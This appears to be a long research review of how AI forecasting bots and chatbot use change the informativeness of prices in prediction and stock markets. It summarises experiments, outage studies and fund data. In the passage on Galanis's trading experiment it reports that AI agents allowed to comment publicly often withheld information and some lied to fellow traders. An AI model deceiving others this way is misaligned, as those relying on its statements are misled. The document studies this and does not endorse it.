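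Bots also do well in open competition. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. He works with Preseen, a company that makes such bots.

Specialised forecasting systems search for news, generate several forecasts and combine them, but many traders will just ask a chatbot. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems. Without search, the Claude models that Li and colleagues tested had a mean squared error of 0.183 to 0.192 on recent Polymarket questions. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of all questions that ended in "yes", would have produced an error of 0.216. Newer or more expensive versions of Claude did no better than older or cheaper ones.

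Even the best AI forecasters do poorly on some kinds of questions, and these weaknesses matter more when many traders share them. Alexander notes that both superforecasters and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one by November. Traders who bought or sold to match that forecast would have held the price near 5 cents. AI systems also did markedly worse in 2025 on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

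The evidence from real trading consists mostly of founders' claims about their own companies. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one founder claims that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another claims to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio. The post accepts both claims, though it grants that the stock market result could be luck. Unsuccessful founders also have less reason to publicize their results, so these accounts are weak evidence of what a typical AI trader earns.

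### How much of the trading bots do

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of trading that bots do on Kalshi or Polymarket. Such a figure also wouldn't measure how much trading relies on AI forecasts, because many bots don't use forecasts. Some offer to both buy and sell all day and earn the small gap between the two prices, and others look for contracts whose prices contradict each other.

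Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can spot accounts that trade too often to be run by hand. They can't see whether a language model chose the trades. A person who asks a chatbot for a probability and enters the order herself would look like any other human trader, even though she is copying the model's forecast just as a bot would.

The founder with the $2 million told the blog that he couldn't repeat his success because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. This is what return decay would look like in a prediction market, but it is only indirect evidence from one person.

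### What AI traders learn from each other's trades

Prices can also lose information when AI traders fail to understand one another. Galanis tested this by having three AI agents with private clues trade one contract under the same scoring rule, with b = 100. The contract's payout depended on three yes/no facts about a company, such as whether its sales in country A would exceed 1 million, and each fact had an even chance of being true. The agents took turns trading for three, six or nine rounds.

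In the easiest version, the contract paid $1 if at least two of three facts were true, and all three were. An agent who knew that fact A was true should have moved the price to $0.75. The next agent, who knew that fact B was true, could infer A from that price and move it to $1.

The hardest version paid only if exactly two facts were true. All three were true again, so the contract was worth nothing. Each agent knew two facts and had to work out the third:

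1. Agent 1 knows that B and C are true. The answer depends on A, so the price should be $0.50. Had B and C both been false, agent 1 would have moved the price to zero, so everyone can now rule that out.
2. Agent 2 knows that A and C are true and also can't decide, so the price stays at $0.50.
3. Agent 3 knows that A and B are true. If C were false, agent 2 would have known that B was true, because agent 1's trade had ruled out B and C both being false. Agent 2 would then have moved the price to $1. The price did not move, so C must be true, and agent 3 should sell until the price is zero.

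Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Some teams had three copies of one model, and others mixed different models. The median market priced the true outcome at $0.91.

| Version | Median price on the true outcome, January | Markets that ended within $0.10 of the truth, four most capable January teams | Same measure, April models |
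|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | almost $1 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | almost $1 | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | $0.73 | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | $0.50 | 22.2% | 16.7% |

Some markets had very large errors that the medians don't reflect. Across all January markets, the squared error averaged 0.266, worse than a constant price of $0.50 would have scored. In the very hard version, 30.3% of markets ended more than $0.90 from the truth.

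In April, Galanis repeated the experiment in 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier versions. In the hardest version, they were confidently wrong in only 10.4% of markets, but two thirds of the markets in that version ended close to $0.50. A price near $0.50 is less likely to mislead people than a confidently wrong one, but it is no more informative.

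People also have trouble reasoning several levels deep about what others would do. In an experiment that Galanis cites, only 44% of participants reasoned three levels deep, and 22% reasoned four levels deep.

Several obvious remedies made no clear difference, including longer trading, instructions to plan ahead and a summary of earlier markets. Letting the agents post public comments didn't help either. They could have told each other the facts, but they often withheld what they knew, and some lied. More capable teams had fewer markets that went badly wrong, but their typical market was no more accurate.

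More capable agents earned more, mostly at the expense of weaker ones. Galanis estimates that an agent that gained one point on a general index of AI ability earned about £10 more per market if the other two stayed the same. If all three gained a point, each earned only about £3 more. Traders therefore have a strong reason to upgrade their AI even when the group as a whole gains little.

Each agent in this experiment had its own clues, so shared errors can't explain the failures. Together the agents had the information, but they did not always get it into the price. In a real market with many AI traders, this problem would add to any loss from copying.

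### Who brings in the new information

If most traders copy an AI, a price can still be informative as long as a few people know something else. *Price formation in field prediction markets* (2024), by Bossaerts and colleagues, suggests that the information in prices normally comes from a few traders anyway. According to Galanis's summary, the study examined real prediction markets that used the logarithmic scoring rule and identified informed traders from their behaviour alone. These traders were a small minority, and only they earned the profits expected of informed traders. Markets that included them forecast better than markets that didn't.

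So the share of traders who copy AI matters less than whether the informed few keep trading. The scoring rule shows how copying could discourage them. Suppose Tess lives in a town where a factory may close, and she learns that the chance of closure is 90%. If the price is still $0.50, she expects to make about $37 by moving it to $0.90.

If traders with an AI forecast have already moved the price to $0.70, Tess expects to make only $12. The other $25 has gone to people who used public facts that anyone could have gotten from the same AI. The amounts add up because the total payout under the rule depends on the distance between the first price and the last. If asking around town costs Tess $20 worth of her time, she will do it when she expects to make $37 but not when she expects to make $12.

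A wrong AI forecast has the opposite effect. If the copiers had moved the price down to $0.30, Tess could expect to make $79 by correcting it. But she has to at least suspect that the AI is wrong before she starts asking around.

Software that picks out informed traders and copies them, as Weller thinks some algorithms do in the stock market, could cut her profit further.

Insiders have the information that AI forecasters most clearly lack. An employee who knows her company will delay a product can sell contracts on an on-time launch, and outsiders will see the price fall before any public document explains why. Traders who copy AI forecasts may make it easier for her to sell, because they will keep buying at the price the public record supports.

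Those copiers lose the money that Tess makes. If they come to think they are often trading against an insider, they may stop trading, which would leave her with nobody to trade with. Insider trading may also be illegal or break the employee's contract. A market that relies on insiders for its independent information therefore gets it at the expense of its other traders.

### Forecasts that start from the market price

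Many AI forecasters look up the current price of a contract before giving a probability. This usually makes the forecast more accurate, but traders may then learn little from it that they couldn't learn from the price.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench to measure how much AI forecasters add. For questions taken from prediction markets, the test's organisers include the market price in the instructions. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the organisers' own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts less accurate on average.

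The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6 on these questions. Most other entries did much worse. Dominus reports that 442 of 527 were reliably worse than the market price, and that none was reliably better after allowing for the number of entries tested. This is a hard standard because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price in the instructions. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than someone who repeated the older price.

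Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasts, found that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. The company's *Not So Fast* gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures prices swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's forecasters hardly changed their predictions and were right. *Not So Fast* argues that an AI that follows market prices would have moved with the market.

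Researchers have also asked whether combining an AI forecast with the price does better than either alone. The answer depends on the AI and on the market:

- *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that its system did slightly worse than prices in liquid markets, where many people trade. The best combination still gave the system about a third of the weight, and it beat both the system and the price. On ForecastBench, where the system did better than the market, the price added nothing.
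- In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), Vaticinus Research examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026. The information that leading models added to a liquid market's price stayed near zero, and it did not grow as the models did. In the one round with human data, superforecasters added more than ten times as much.
- *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied contracts on whether somebody will say a particular word, for instance a manager on a call with investors. Forecasts were better calibrated when the AI treated the price as a starting point to question, mainly in cases where the price was neither high nor low. Combining the two again improved accuracy.

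General models that repeat market prices do little harm by themselves, but a trader who acts on an outdated price can. In Dominus's data, the ten-day-old prices had a squared error of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the newer ones. A bot that trades towards the older price pushes the market back towards its level before the latest news.

A forecast that does add something creates a different problem once many traders use it. Suppose the other traders' information has put a contract at $0.50, while an AI that reads the public record says 70%. Suppose also that the right weight for the AI is one third, as in the liquid markets above. The best estimate is then

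⅔ × 0.50 + ⅓ × 0.70 = 0.567

One trader who uses this formula improves the price by moving it to $0.567. The next trader's software combines that new price with the same AI forecast and gets 0.611. After five such traders the price is $0.67, and after ten it is $0.697. By then the AI forecast has nearly all the weight, and the price reflects almost nothing of what the other traders knew.

Each trader followed a formula that had worked well on past data. In those data the price reflected little or none of the AI forecast, but here it reflected more after every trade. The other traders could sell as the price rose if they had enough money and trusted their own information. *Forecasting Future Language* used historical prices and did not study this feedback. Such studies can show how much the first user of a forecast will gain, but not how later users will affect the price.

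Metaculus's tournaments give some idea of how much these users would have in common. In spring 2026, its twelve best house bots all got their news from one service, AskNews, and had nearly the same instructions, including advice to put extra weight on the status quo. The independent bot that won the tournament also used AskNews, along with several other sources.

Adding more bots did not correct the errors they shared or make up for the weaker ones. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots together nearly matched the professionals, while the median of all 274 scored −12.08. A market gives more influence to traders with more money, so the weakest bots would matter less once they had lost money.

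### New knowledge or better calibration

A forecaster can improve a price without knowing anything new. If events that trade at 10 cents happen only 5% of the time, anybody who notices the pattern can sell them and make the prices more accurate. Statisticians separate this kind of improvement from real knowledge with a formula that Li and colleagues also use:

squared error = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

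Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how often the answer is "yes". Suppose that 30 of 100 events happen. Someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an error of 0.21, all of it uncertainty. A better-informed forecaster gives 50 of the events a 10% chance and the other 50 a 50% chance. Events in both groups happen at the stated rates, so the error falls to 0.17, and the reduction of 0.04 is resolution.

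Copying an AI's forecasts can reduce miscalibration, and it can add resolution when the AI uses public information better than the traders did. But it can't distinguish events that only a local observer could tell apart.

Some markets may contain little beyond public facts even without AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a comparison between prediction markets for film revenues and a simple formula based on the number of screens and Google searches. The markets improved on the formula by 6%, which the post argues is more than it sounds, because revenues run from about $100,000 to $100 million and the comparison used a logarithmic scale. An AI could probably supply most of what the formula does, but a market whose traders copy AI forecasts might lose the additional 6%.

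### Which markets are most exposed

Thinly traded markets are the most exposed, because a few people with the same forecast can set the price and there may be nobody to correct them. Galanis describes a field experiment, *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), in which Rasooly and Rozzi traded in 817 prediction markets to push prices in random directions. Prices were still affected 60 days later. These trades contained no information, so other traders could have profited by reversing them. An error from a popular AI might last longer, since a trader who suspected that the price was wrong might check it with the same AI and get a forecast that matched it.

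A distant payoff date makes this worse. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI services for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch read 212 sources in five minutes, charged $8 and answered 7%. Preseen answered 8.8%. Both answers fall within a human superforecaster's estimate of 5–10%, so there is no sign that either was wrong.

Suppose that an event has a 2% chance of happening, that its contract pays out in 14 years, and that traders who copy AI forecasts hold the price at 7 cents. A trader who knows better can pay 93 cents for a "no" contract that is worth 98 cents on average at payout. That returns about 0.4% a year, less than a government bond normally pays, so few people would bother. If the same contract paid out next month, the trader would earn about 5% in a month.

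The third risk factor is that people answer the market's question mainly from published documents. Copiers then compete directly with the people who used to read those documents, and there are few local observers or insiders to replace those readers. A market on a treaty or a scientific milestone ten years away can have all three problems at once, and nobody will know for years whether its price was accurate.

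Contracts on next month's inflation figure also depend largely on public data, but they are probably among the least exposed. The official figure comes out on a fixed date, so traders who copy a bad forecast all lose money within weeks. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), cited by Galanis, found that Kalshi's markets predicted American inflation and growth figures at least as well as professional forecasters.

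In a July 2026 Financial Times test that Dominus describes, AI had already matched the market on one question of this type, the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The newspaper took this to mean that the AI couldn't spot where the market was wrong. If so, traders who copy the AI would leave prices in such markets about as informative as before, provided that the people who set those prices keep doing their own analysis.

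Busy markets that depend on private facts, such as a company's launch date, probably have some protection too. A copied forecast may set the price for a while, but an employee or supplier who knows better can profit quickly by correcting it. The protection is weakest in small markets of this kind, where the correction might earn the insider only $12.

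## What stock markets have shown since investors began using AI

Unlike a prediction-market contract, a share never settles at a known true value. Researchers studying AI's effect on share prices therefore compare them with an outcome that becomes known later, usually the company's profits.

### Checking prices against later profits

Hombert (2021), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?*, explains the best-known version of this test, which Bai, Philippon and Savov published in 2016. They forecast companies' future earnings from their current accounts, then added the current share price and forecast the earnings again. The improvement measures what the price adds:

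gain from the price = R² with accounts and price − R² with accounts only

R² is the share of the variation in earnings that a forecast explains. If the accounts explain 50% of the variation and the accounts and price together explain 56%, the price adds six percentage points.

This gain rose over about 50 years of American data, starting well before investment firms widely adopted algorithms in the early 2000s. Hombert thinks AI continued a trend that computers had started by making companies cheaper to analyse.

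*Where Has All the Data Gone?* (Farboodi, Matray, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran, 2020) found that prices became more informative for large companies but less informative for companies outside the S&P 500. The paper's explanation is that large companies generate far more data and have longer accounting histories, so better technology helped investors most with those companies.

Dessaint, Frésard and Foucault reported in a 2020 working paper that forecasts of near-term earnings kept improving after the early 2000s, while forecasts of long-term earnings got worse. Much of the new data, such as the number of visits to a retailer's website, mainly helps predict the next quarter. Hombert points out that everyone will know next quarter's earnings soon anyway, so a price that predicts them is of little use to a company deciding whether to build a factory.

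These trends began before ChatGPT, and the same test will take years to show ChatGPT's effects. Researchers can't check how well prices at the end of 2023 predicted earnings five years ahead until they have the accounts for 2028. The test also can't show whether the information in a price came from new facts or better readings, the distinction Shimao draws. A price that reflects Ruth's visit to the supplier will predict earnings better than a few accounting figures do, and so will a price that reflects a better reading of the footnotes.

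### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

ChatGPT sometimes goes down unexpectedly, for reasons unrelated to the stock market. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used these outages as a natural experiment, because they cut off investors' access to ChatGPT while leaving most other things unchanged. If trading drops during outages, some investors were probably relying on ChatGPT.

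During eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average, according to Lee in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. The drop was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a finding that it was also larger for companies with many institutional shareholders that trade in and out quickly.

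Each trade also moved the price less during the outages, and returns varied less. An earlier draft, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), also reports narrower bid-ask spreads. The spread is the gap between the price at which dealers buy a share and the higher price at which they sell it, and dealers widen it when they fear that customers know more than they do. All three changes suggest that some informed traders had stopped trading.

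Cheng and colleagues then used the fall in each company's trading to estimate how much its investors relied on ChatGPT. Companies with more AI-assisted trading had more informative prices in the long run. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the drop in trading, because it compares different companies instead of the same company with and without ChatGPT. For example, a company in the news may attract both ChatGPT users and careful researchers, and the researchers could be the reason its price is more informative.

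Cheng doubts that the benefit would survive if everyone used the tool. He told Lee that the improvement came from a fairly small number of users, and that if most of the market followed a single AI, there would be only one opinion. Anyone who saw that the AI was wrong might fail to move the price, because 98% of the money could be going the other way.

### When private investors lose the same adviser

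Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied private investors' trading during 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 shares that private investors trade heavily, she compared each five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. These investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages.

She also found signs that ChatGPT makes investors think alike. Measures of disagreement based on unusual trading volume rose during outages, and share prices moved together less. The strongest common pattern explained 14.1% of the movement of shares within an industry during outages, compared with 20.8% in normal times.

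Both studies found that each trade moved prices less during ChatGPT outages, by 15% in Xiaoxue He's data. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the absence of informed traders, while Xiaoxue He suggests that private investors went back to buying shares that had fallen overnight, which made it easier for others to sell. If ChatGPT normally leads these investors to follow the same signal instead, an outage could make the market work more smoothly.

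Whether price changes last helps distinguish between the explanations. When private investors sold heavily in normal times, prices fell further over the next 15 minutes but recovered within three days, as they would after an overreaction. This pattern weakened or reversed during outages, and it was also weaker for companies with a lot of recent news. After heavy buying, prices tended to keep rising for several days, which fits informed trading better.

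The evidence for overreaction is fairly weak. Many of the differences between ChatGPT outages and normal times were only about 1.7 to 1.9 times their standard error. The data cover 1.56 million intervals but only 21 outages, so a few unusual days could strongly affect the results. If ChatGPT normally pushed private investors to trade in the same direction, the most direct sign would be a change in how lopsided their buying and selling was during outages. There was no reliable change, although the balance did fluctuate more.

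Some private investors also appear to follow ChatGPT's advice. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that these investors' trades started to match ChatGPT's interpretation of news almost immediately after its release, and that the match nearly disappeared during outages. It also reports that ChatGPT predicted returns better than FinBERT, an AI tool that many institutions used. Following ChatGPT could therefore have helped private investors while making their trades more alike.

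### What a short interruption can't show

A ChatGPT outage shows what happens when investors suddenly lose a tool they are used to, not what the market would be like if they had never had it. Suppose price informativeness was 0.60 when investors phoned shop managers, and fell to 0.55 when they replaced the calls with ChatGPT. During an outage, informativeness falls to 0.45 because investors have lost ChatGPT and can't rebuild their contacts in an afternoon. A researcher comparing the outage with a normal day would conclude that ChatGPT had raised informativeness by 0.10, even though adopting it had lowered informativeness by 0.05.

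Outages can also make ChatGPT look less important than it is, because investors can wait an hour for it to return or use Claude or Gemini instead, and prices already reflect what they did before it went down. These experiments are therefore good evidence that investors use ChatGPT and that trading changes without it, but weak evidence about its long-run effect on research.

Italy had a longer interruption when its regulator banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 for about a month, according to WashU's *How Italy's ChatGPT ban hurt businesses, economy*. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. Any change at a company affected both groups, but only the Italian analysts lost access to ChatGPT.

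The Italian analysts issued fewer forecasts, and their forecasts became less accurate. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an asset manager's summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that analysts became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast and issued forecasts 29.0% less often. The effect was stronger for analysts whose earlier reports resembled AI writing. Without ChatGPT, analysts also relied more on information about the whole industry, which suggests it had been helping them with details of individual companies.

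Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements during the ban, as they would if prices had reflected less of the news beforehand. Bid-ask spreads also widened. These results are harder to interpret than the comparison between analysts, because the ban also affected the companies themselves. Mirova reports that Italian companies with high exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%, and uncertainty about their business could have widened spreads even if analysts' work had not changed.

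ChatGPT had been available for only four months when the ban began, so few analysts could have lost skills or contacts by relying on it. This reduces the problem in the Omar example and makes the results reasonable evidence that early adoption improved analysts' work. Because the period was so short, the results can't show what happens after years of dependence.

### Funds that hire AI experts

The best evidence on slower changes comes from Huang and You's *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, which covers 3,642 actively managed American stock funds between 2010 and 2023. Huang and You used a language model to identify managers with AI training or experience from their biographies, and checked its answers by hand. They counted a fund as an AI fund from the quarter it first hired such a manager. By 2023 there were 172 AI funds, about 8% of the sample, managing $2.2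 trillion.

Huang and You tested whether funds bought shares before a company's profits rose and sold them before profits fell. They measured each trade as a share of the fund's portfolio and the change in profits as a share of the company's assets. The table shows how much more closely AI funds' trades matched later changes in profits.

| Profits over | AI funds compared with other funds | Change after adopting AI, compared with similar funds | Same comparison, only shares held throughout |
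|---|---|---|---|
| Next four quarters | +0.475 | +0.499 | +0.541 |
| Quarters 9 to 12 | −0.132 | −0.530 | −0.504 |

According to the first column, when an AI fund bought shares worth 1% of its portfolio, the company's profits over the next year tended to grow more than when another fund made the same purchase, by about half a percentage point of the company's assets. By the third year, the difference had reversed. The long-term result is only twice its standard error in that column, but it is larger and clearer in the other two.

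Huang and You explain the shift by arguing that AI makes short-term work more profitable, so managers spend less of their limited attention on the long term. A model can learn to forecast next quarter from many past quarters, but ten years of quarterly data contain fewer than 30 usable cases for forecasts three years ahead. A correct forecast of next quarter's earnings also pays off sooner and with less risk.

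Funds that were already interested in quick trades might be more likely to hire AI experts, which would make AI look like the cause. Huang and You tried to rule this out in several ways:

- **Similar funds.** They paired each AI fund with another fund of similar size, age, turnover (how quickly it replaces its holdings) and number of shares just before adoption. Turnover was almost identical in the two groups before, at 0.598 and 0.600, and then rose to 0.811 in the AI funds and 0.607 in the others.
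- **The same shares.** They repeated the test using only shares that a fund held both before and after adoption, so the result doesn't come from switching to companies whose near-term profits are easier to predict.
- **Reasons for adopting AI that are unrelated to trading style.** They predicted adoption from whether a fund's managers in 2010 had attended universities strong in AI, and from how far its office was from an AI hub. Neither was related to the horizon of funds' trading in 2000–2009, before most of them adopted AI.
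- **Outside improvements in AI.** The short-term shift grew after Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It also grew for companies when satellite images of their sites became available to investors.

No single test is conclusive. For example, funds near AI hubs may have come to differ in other ways after 2010. But the tests have different weaknesses, and their results agree.

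Huang and You found that the prices of shares with more AI-fund ownership predicted near-term earnings better and long-term earnings worse. To check that the funds hadn't simply picked such companies, Huang and You compared shares whose existing owner adopted AI with similar shares that no AI fund owned, and found the same result. The measures they used included the one from Bai, Philippon and Savov.

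The companies' investment also responded less to their share prices. Huang and You note that this does not necessarily make investment worse, since managers who trust the price less can rely more on their own knowledge of the company.

Most of the period studied came before ChatGPT, so the findings describe specialist machine learning rather than people copying a chatbot. A shift to shorter horizons is also a different problem from investors making the same errors. Even if every fund used its own data and reached its own conclusions, the market would lose information if they all stopped studying what a company will earn in three years.

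### AI-written posts on two investment sites

*Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI affects the information that investors read on social media. The study used AI-detection software on over 130,000 articles and messages from June 2022 to December 2024, from the edited site Seeking Alpha and the loosely moderated forum WallStreetBets.

In the five days after an AI-written article about a company appeared on Seeking Alpha, the company's share price was steadier and its bid-ask spread narrower, but only by 2–3% of a standard deviation. After AI-written posts on WallStreetBets, trading volume was higher by about 10% of a standard deviation, volatility also rose, and spreads did not narrow.

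Shares discussed on WallStreetBets were also more likely to make lottery-like jumps around the time of AI-written posts. A jump was a share's largest daily gain in 21 days that also ranked in the top tenth of the market. The odds of one were 57% higher on the day of an AI-written post and 32% higher over the next five days. AI did not necessarily cause the jumps, since people may use it to write about shares that are already attracting attention.

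In this first version of the study, the spread of opinion in the comments fell by about 10% after AI-written posts on Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets combined. A revised version by the same team, Hirshleifer and colleagues, found this drop only on Seeking Alpha. On WallStreetBets, commenters instead tended to repeat the tone of the AI-written post. The first version also found that AI-written posts did not predict later returns on either site, but the revision found that they did on Seeking Alpha. The results probably depend on how the researchers measured them, since they changed this much between versions.

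Less disagreement could mean that a clear article had settled a question, or that readers had stopped thinking of objections. If the revised returns are right, the first explanation seems to fit Seeking Alpha better, because prices later moved in the direction of the articles. But the comments are reactions to one article, so they are weak evidence of whether the investors who wrote them also did less research.

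### Have analysts' forecasts become more alike?

Analysts publish their earnings forecasts, so researchers should be able to see whether AI has made them converge. In tests reported in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), AI models' earnings forecasts were on average near the middle of analysts' forecasts, at about the 43rd percentile. But only 41.1% of the models' forecasts fell inside the analysts' range, and many of the others were far above or below it.

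When researchers showed the models the consensus (the average of analysts' forecasts), 59.5% of the models' forecasts fell inside the range. The forecasts also moved further from the earnings that companies later reported. An analyst who copied such an AI would bring her forecast closer to her colleagues' and learn less about the company. Without the consensus, even the strongest models beat the median analyst only 40–43% of the time.

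Actual analysts don't seem to have converged in this way. *Beyond Automation*, by Shanthikumar and Yoo, found that analysts at investment banks that invested in AI produced better and bolder forecasts, especially where private information mattered more and was easier to get. They also covered new companies and industries and took a more active part in earnings calls. The paper concludes that analysts used AI for routine reading and spent the time saved on gathering information. Theory predicts instead that AI will crowd out research. The banks that spend heavily on AI may have had better analysts to begin with, though the results were similar after Morgan Stanley launched its own AI research tool.

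Ko, Gao and Leung (2026), in *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?*, compared analysts' earnings forecasts before and after Bloomberg introduced AI summaries of earnings calls. Once many analysts had the same tool, their forecasts became more spread out and the consensus became less accurate, particularly for large companies. These findings are preliminary, and something else may have made earnings harder to predict at the time.

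More information doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. The data company FactSet added an AI tool to its service in December 2023 at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied 46,853 analyst reports, comparing those that cited FactSet with those that used other data companies. After the change, the FactSet reports drew on 26% more sources and came out sooner after earnings announcements, but their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts.

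The decline was concentrated among analysts with complex portfolios, small teams or several forecasts to revise on the same day. A machine-learning model given the same information did not get worse, so the information was probably sound and the analysts had too much of it to process. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* reports a similar pattern, in which moderate AI use made analysts more accurate but heavy reliance reduced the benefit.

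The share of analyst reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. If more analysts rely on one company's data and AI, an error in either could spread further. But Xue and colleagues found that the evidence within each report became more mixed, with both good and bad signs. Forecasts may later become more alike if overloaded analysts start accepting the AI's conclusion instead of weighing the evidence themselves.

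Private investors have less opportunity to check what a chatbot tells them. Pan, Cui and Yang (2026), in *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?*, collected 2,845 share forecasts from Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports. The forecasts followed the tone and prominence of the sources the tool found, neither of which predicted returns. Investors who followed these forecasts would have been trading together on the most visible opinions. By contrast, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, analysed records from an investment chatbot and found that its use was associated with more informed trading, although shares also became harder to trade.

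### Near-term news and distant profits

Most of the evidence that AI improves prices covers short periods and information that is already public. The table below compares the main studies of prices and trading.

| Study | Who used AI | What happened to prices |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Investors in general, 2023 | More informative, with the largest effects on trading around company news |
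| Xiaoxue He | Private investors, 2023–2024 | Some overreaction to selling over minutes to days, less for companies with a lot of news |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Analysts in Italy, early 2023 | Less efficient during a one-month ban |
| Hirshleifer and colleagues | Authors on two websites, 2022–2024 | Gains over a week on the edited site, but more extreme jumps on the other |
| Huang and You | Professional funds, 2010–2023 | Better at predicting profits within a year, worse at predicting those in the third year |

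Company size and the amount written about a company matter too. CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* summarizes work by Stanco and Chung, who compared American shares in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's launch. Prices became more efficient for companies with plenty of public information, but efficiency changed little or not at all for the others. A before-and-after comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other changes in 2023, but the result matches the older gap between large and small companies.

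Small companies can still benefit, since writers on Seeking Alpha used AI more for companies that few analysts followed. Lopez-Lira and Tang also found that small companies had the most news not yet reflected in their share prices, but their measure covers only a few days. Nobody has shown that AI makes small companies' prices better at predicting profits several years ahead, which is where independent research has the most to add.

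*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* is the only one of these price studies to look for a point at which wider use of AI stops helping. In its model, AI adds information to investors' orders but also makes their errors more alike, so prices improve at first and then get worse as adoption spreads. After ChatGPT's launch, price efficiency rose more for companies whose investors relied more on it, and the gain peaked after about 10.5 months, in October 2023. The timing fits the model, but it would also fit a temporary advantage that faded as investors in other companies caught up.

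## What could keep independent information in prices

### Using several AI models

If traders who use the same AI model share its errors, using different models could help. In the quiz markets run by Begin and colleagues, mixing models lowered the correlation between errors, but ten agents were still equivalent to little more than two independent ones. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* points out that a market can also contain several models and still get most of its orders from one of them.

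Li and Bandyopadhyay put 15 AI agents in a simulated share market, five each running Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which are small models that anyone can download. In one experiment, a company announced that it would lay off a fifth of its staff. Some markets received a factual version of the news, which covered the savings and the loss of a development team. The others received a version that also explained the consequences and described how traders were reacting. Each version ran in 30 markets with matched starting conditions.

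| Model | Agents that traded, factual version | Agents that traded, explanatory version | Share of orders, factual version | Share of orders, explanatory version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.0% | 74.7% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen | 48.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 30.8% |
| Llama | 18.0% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 11.8% |

Each model ran a third of the agents in both versions, so a count of the models in use would have shown no change. But the orders changed a great deal, because Mistral's agents only bought. Across the 30 markets, there were 54 more sell orders than buy orders with the factual text, and 55 more buy orders than sell orders with the explanatory text.

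In a second experiment, about a company issuing new shares, interpretive wording raised Qwen's share of orders by 48 percentage points and lowered Llama's by 61. The changes offset each other, so the balance between buying and selling hardly moved and would not have revealed the shift on its own.

Li and Bandyopadhyay then fixed an analysis plan in advance and tested six new events, with 1,500 matched pairs of markets for each. Both versions of an announcement contained the same facts, but one version added two sentences, one calling a fact favourable and the other calling a different fact unfavourable. On average, this moved 21% of orders from one model to another, and 14% in a repeat with different wording. The same models gained both times in only three of the six events. The added sentences made the text longer, which may explain part of the effect. Investors can't control how announcements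 are written, since companies and journalists write them.

The study did not test whether prices became less accurate. The shares had no true value to compare prices with, and in the first two experiments large standing orders kept the price between 99.5 and 100. Li and Bandyopadhyay use a formula to illustrate what could happen. Suppose that AI users respond three times as strongly to mispricing as all other traders together, whose own error variance is 1. If the AI users are split equally among three models with independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the price's mean squared error is

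(1 + 9 × ⅓) / 16 = 0.25

If they all switch to one better model with a variance of 0.5, the error rises to 0.34. By the same formula, the error would be 0.63 if the wording of an announcement left only one of the three original models trading, with the same total strength. But if the three models' errors have a correlation of 0.4, as Begin and colleagues found across model families, the three-model market has an error of 0.40, which is higher than the 0.34 with the single better model.

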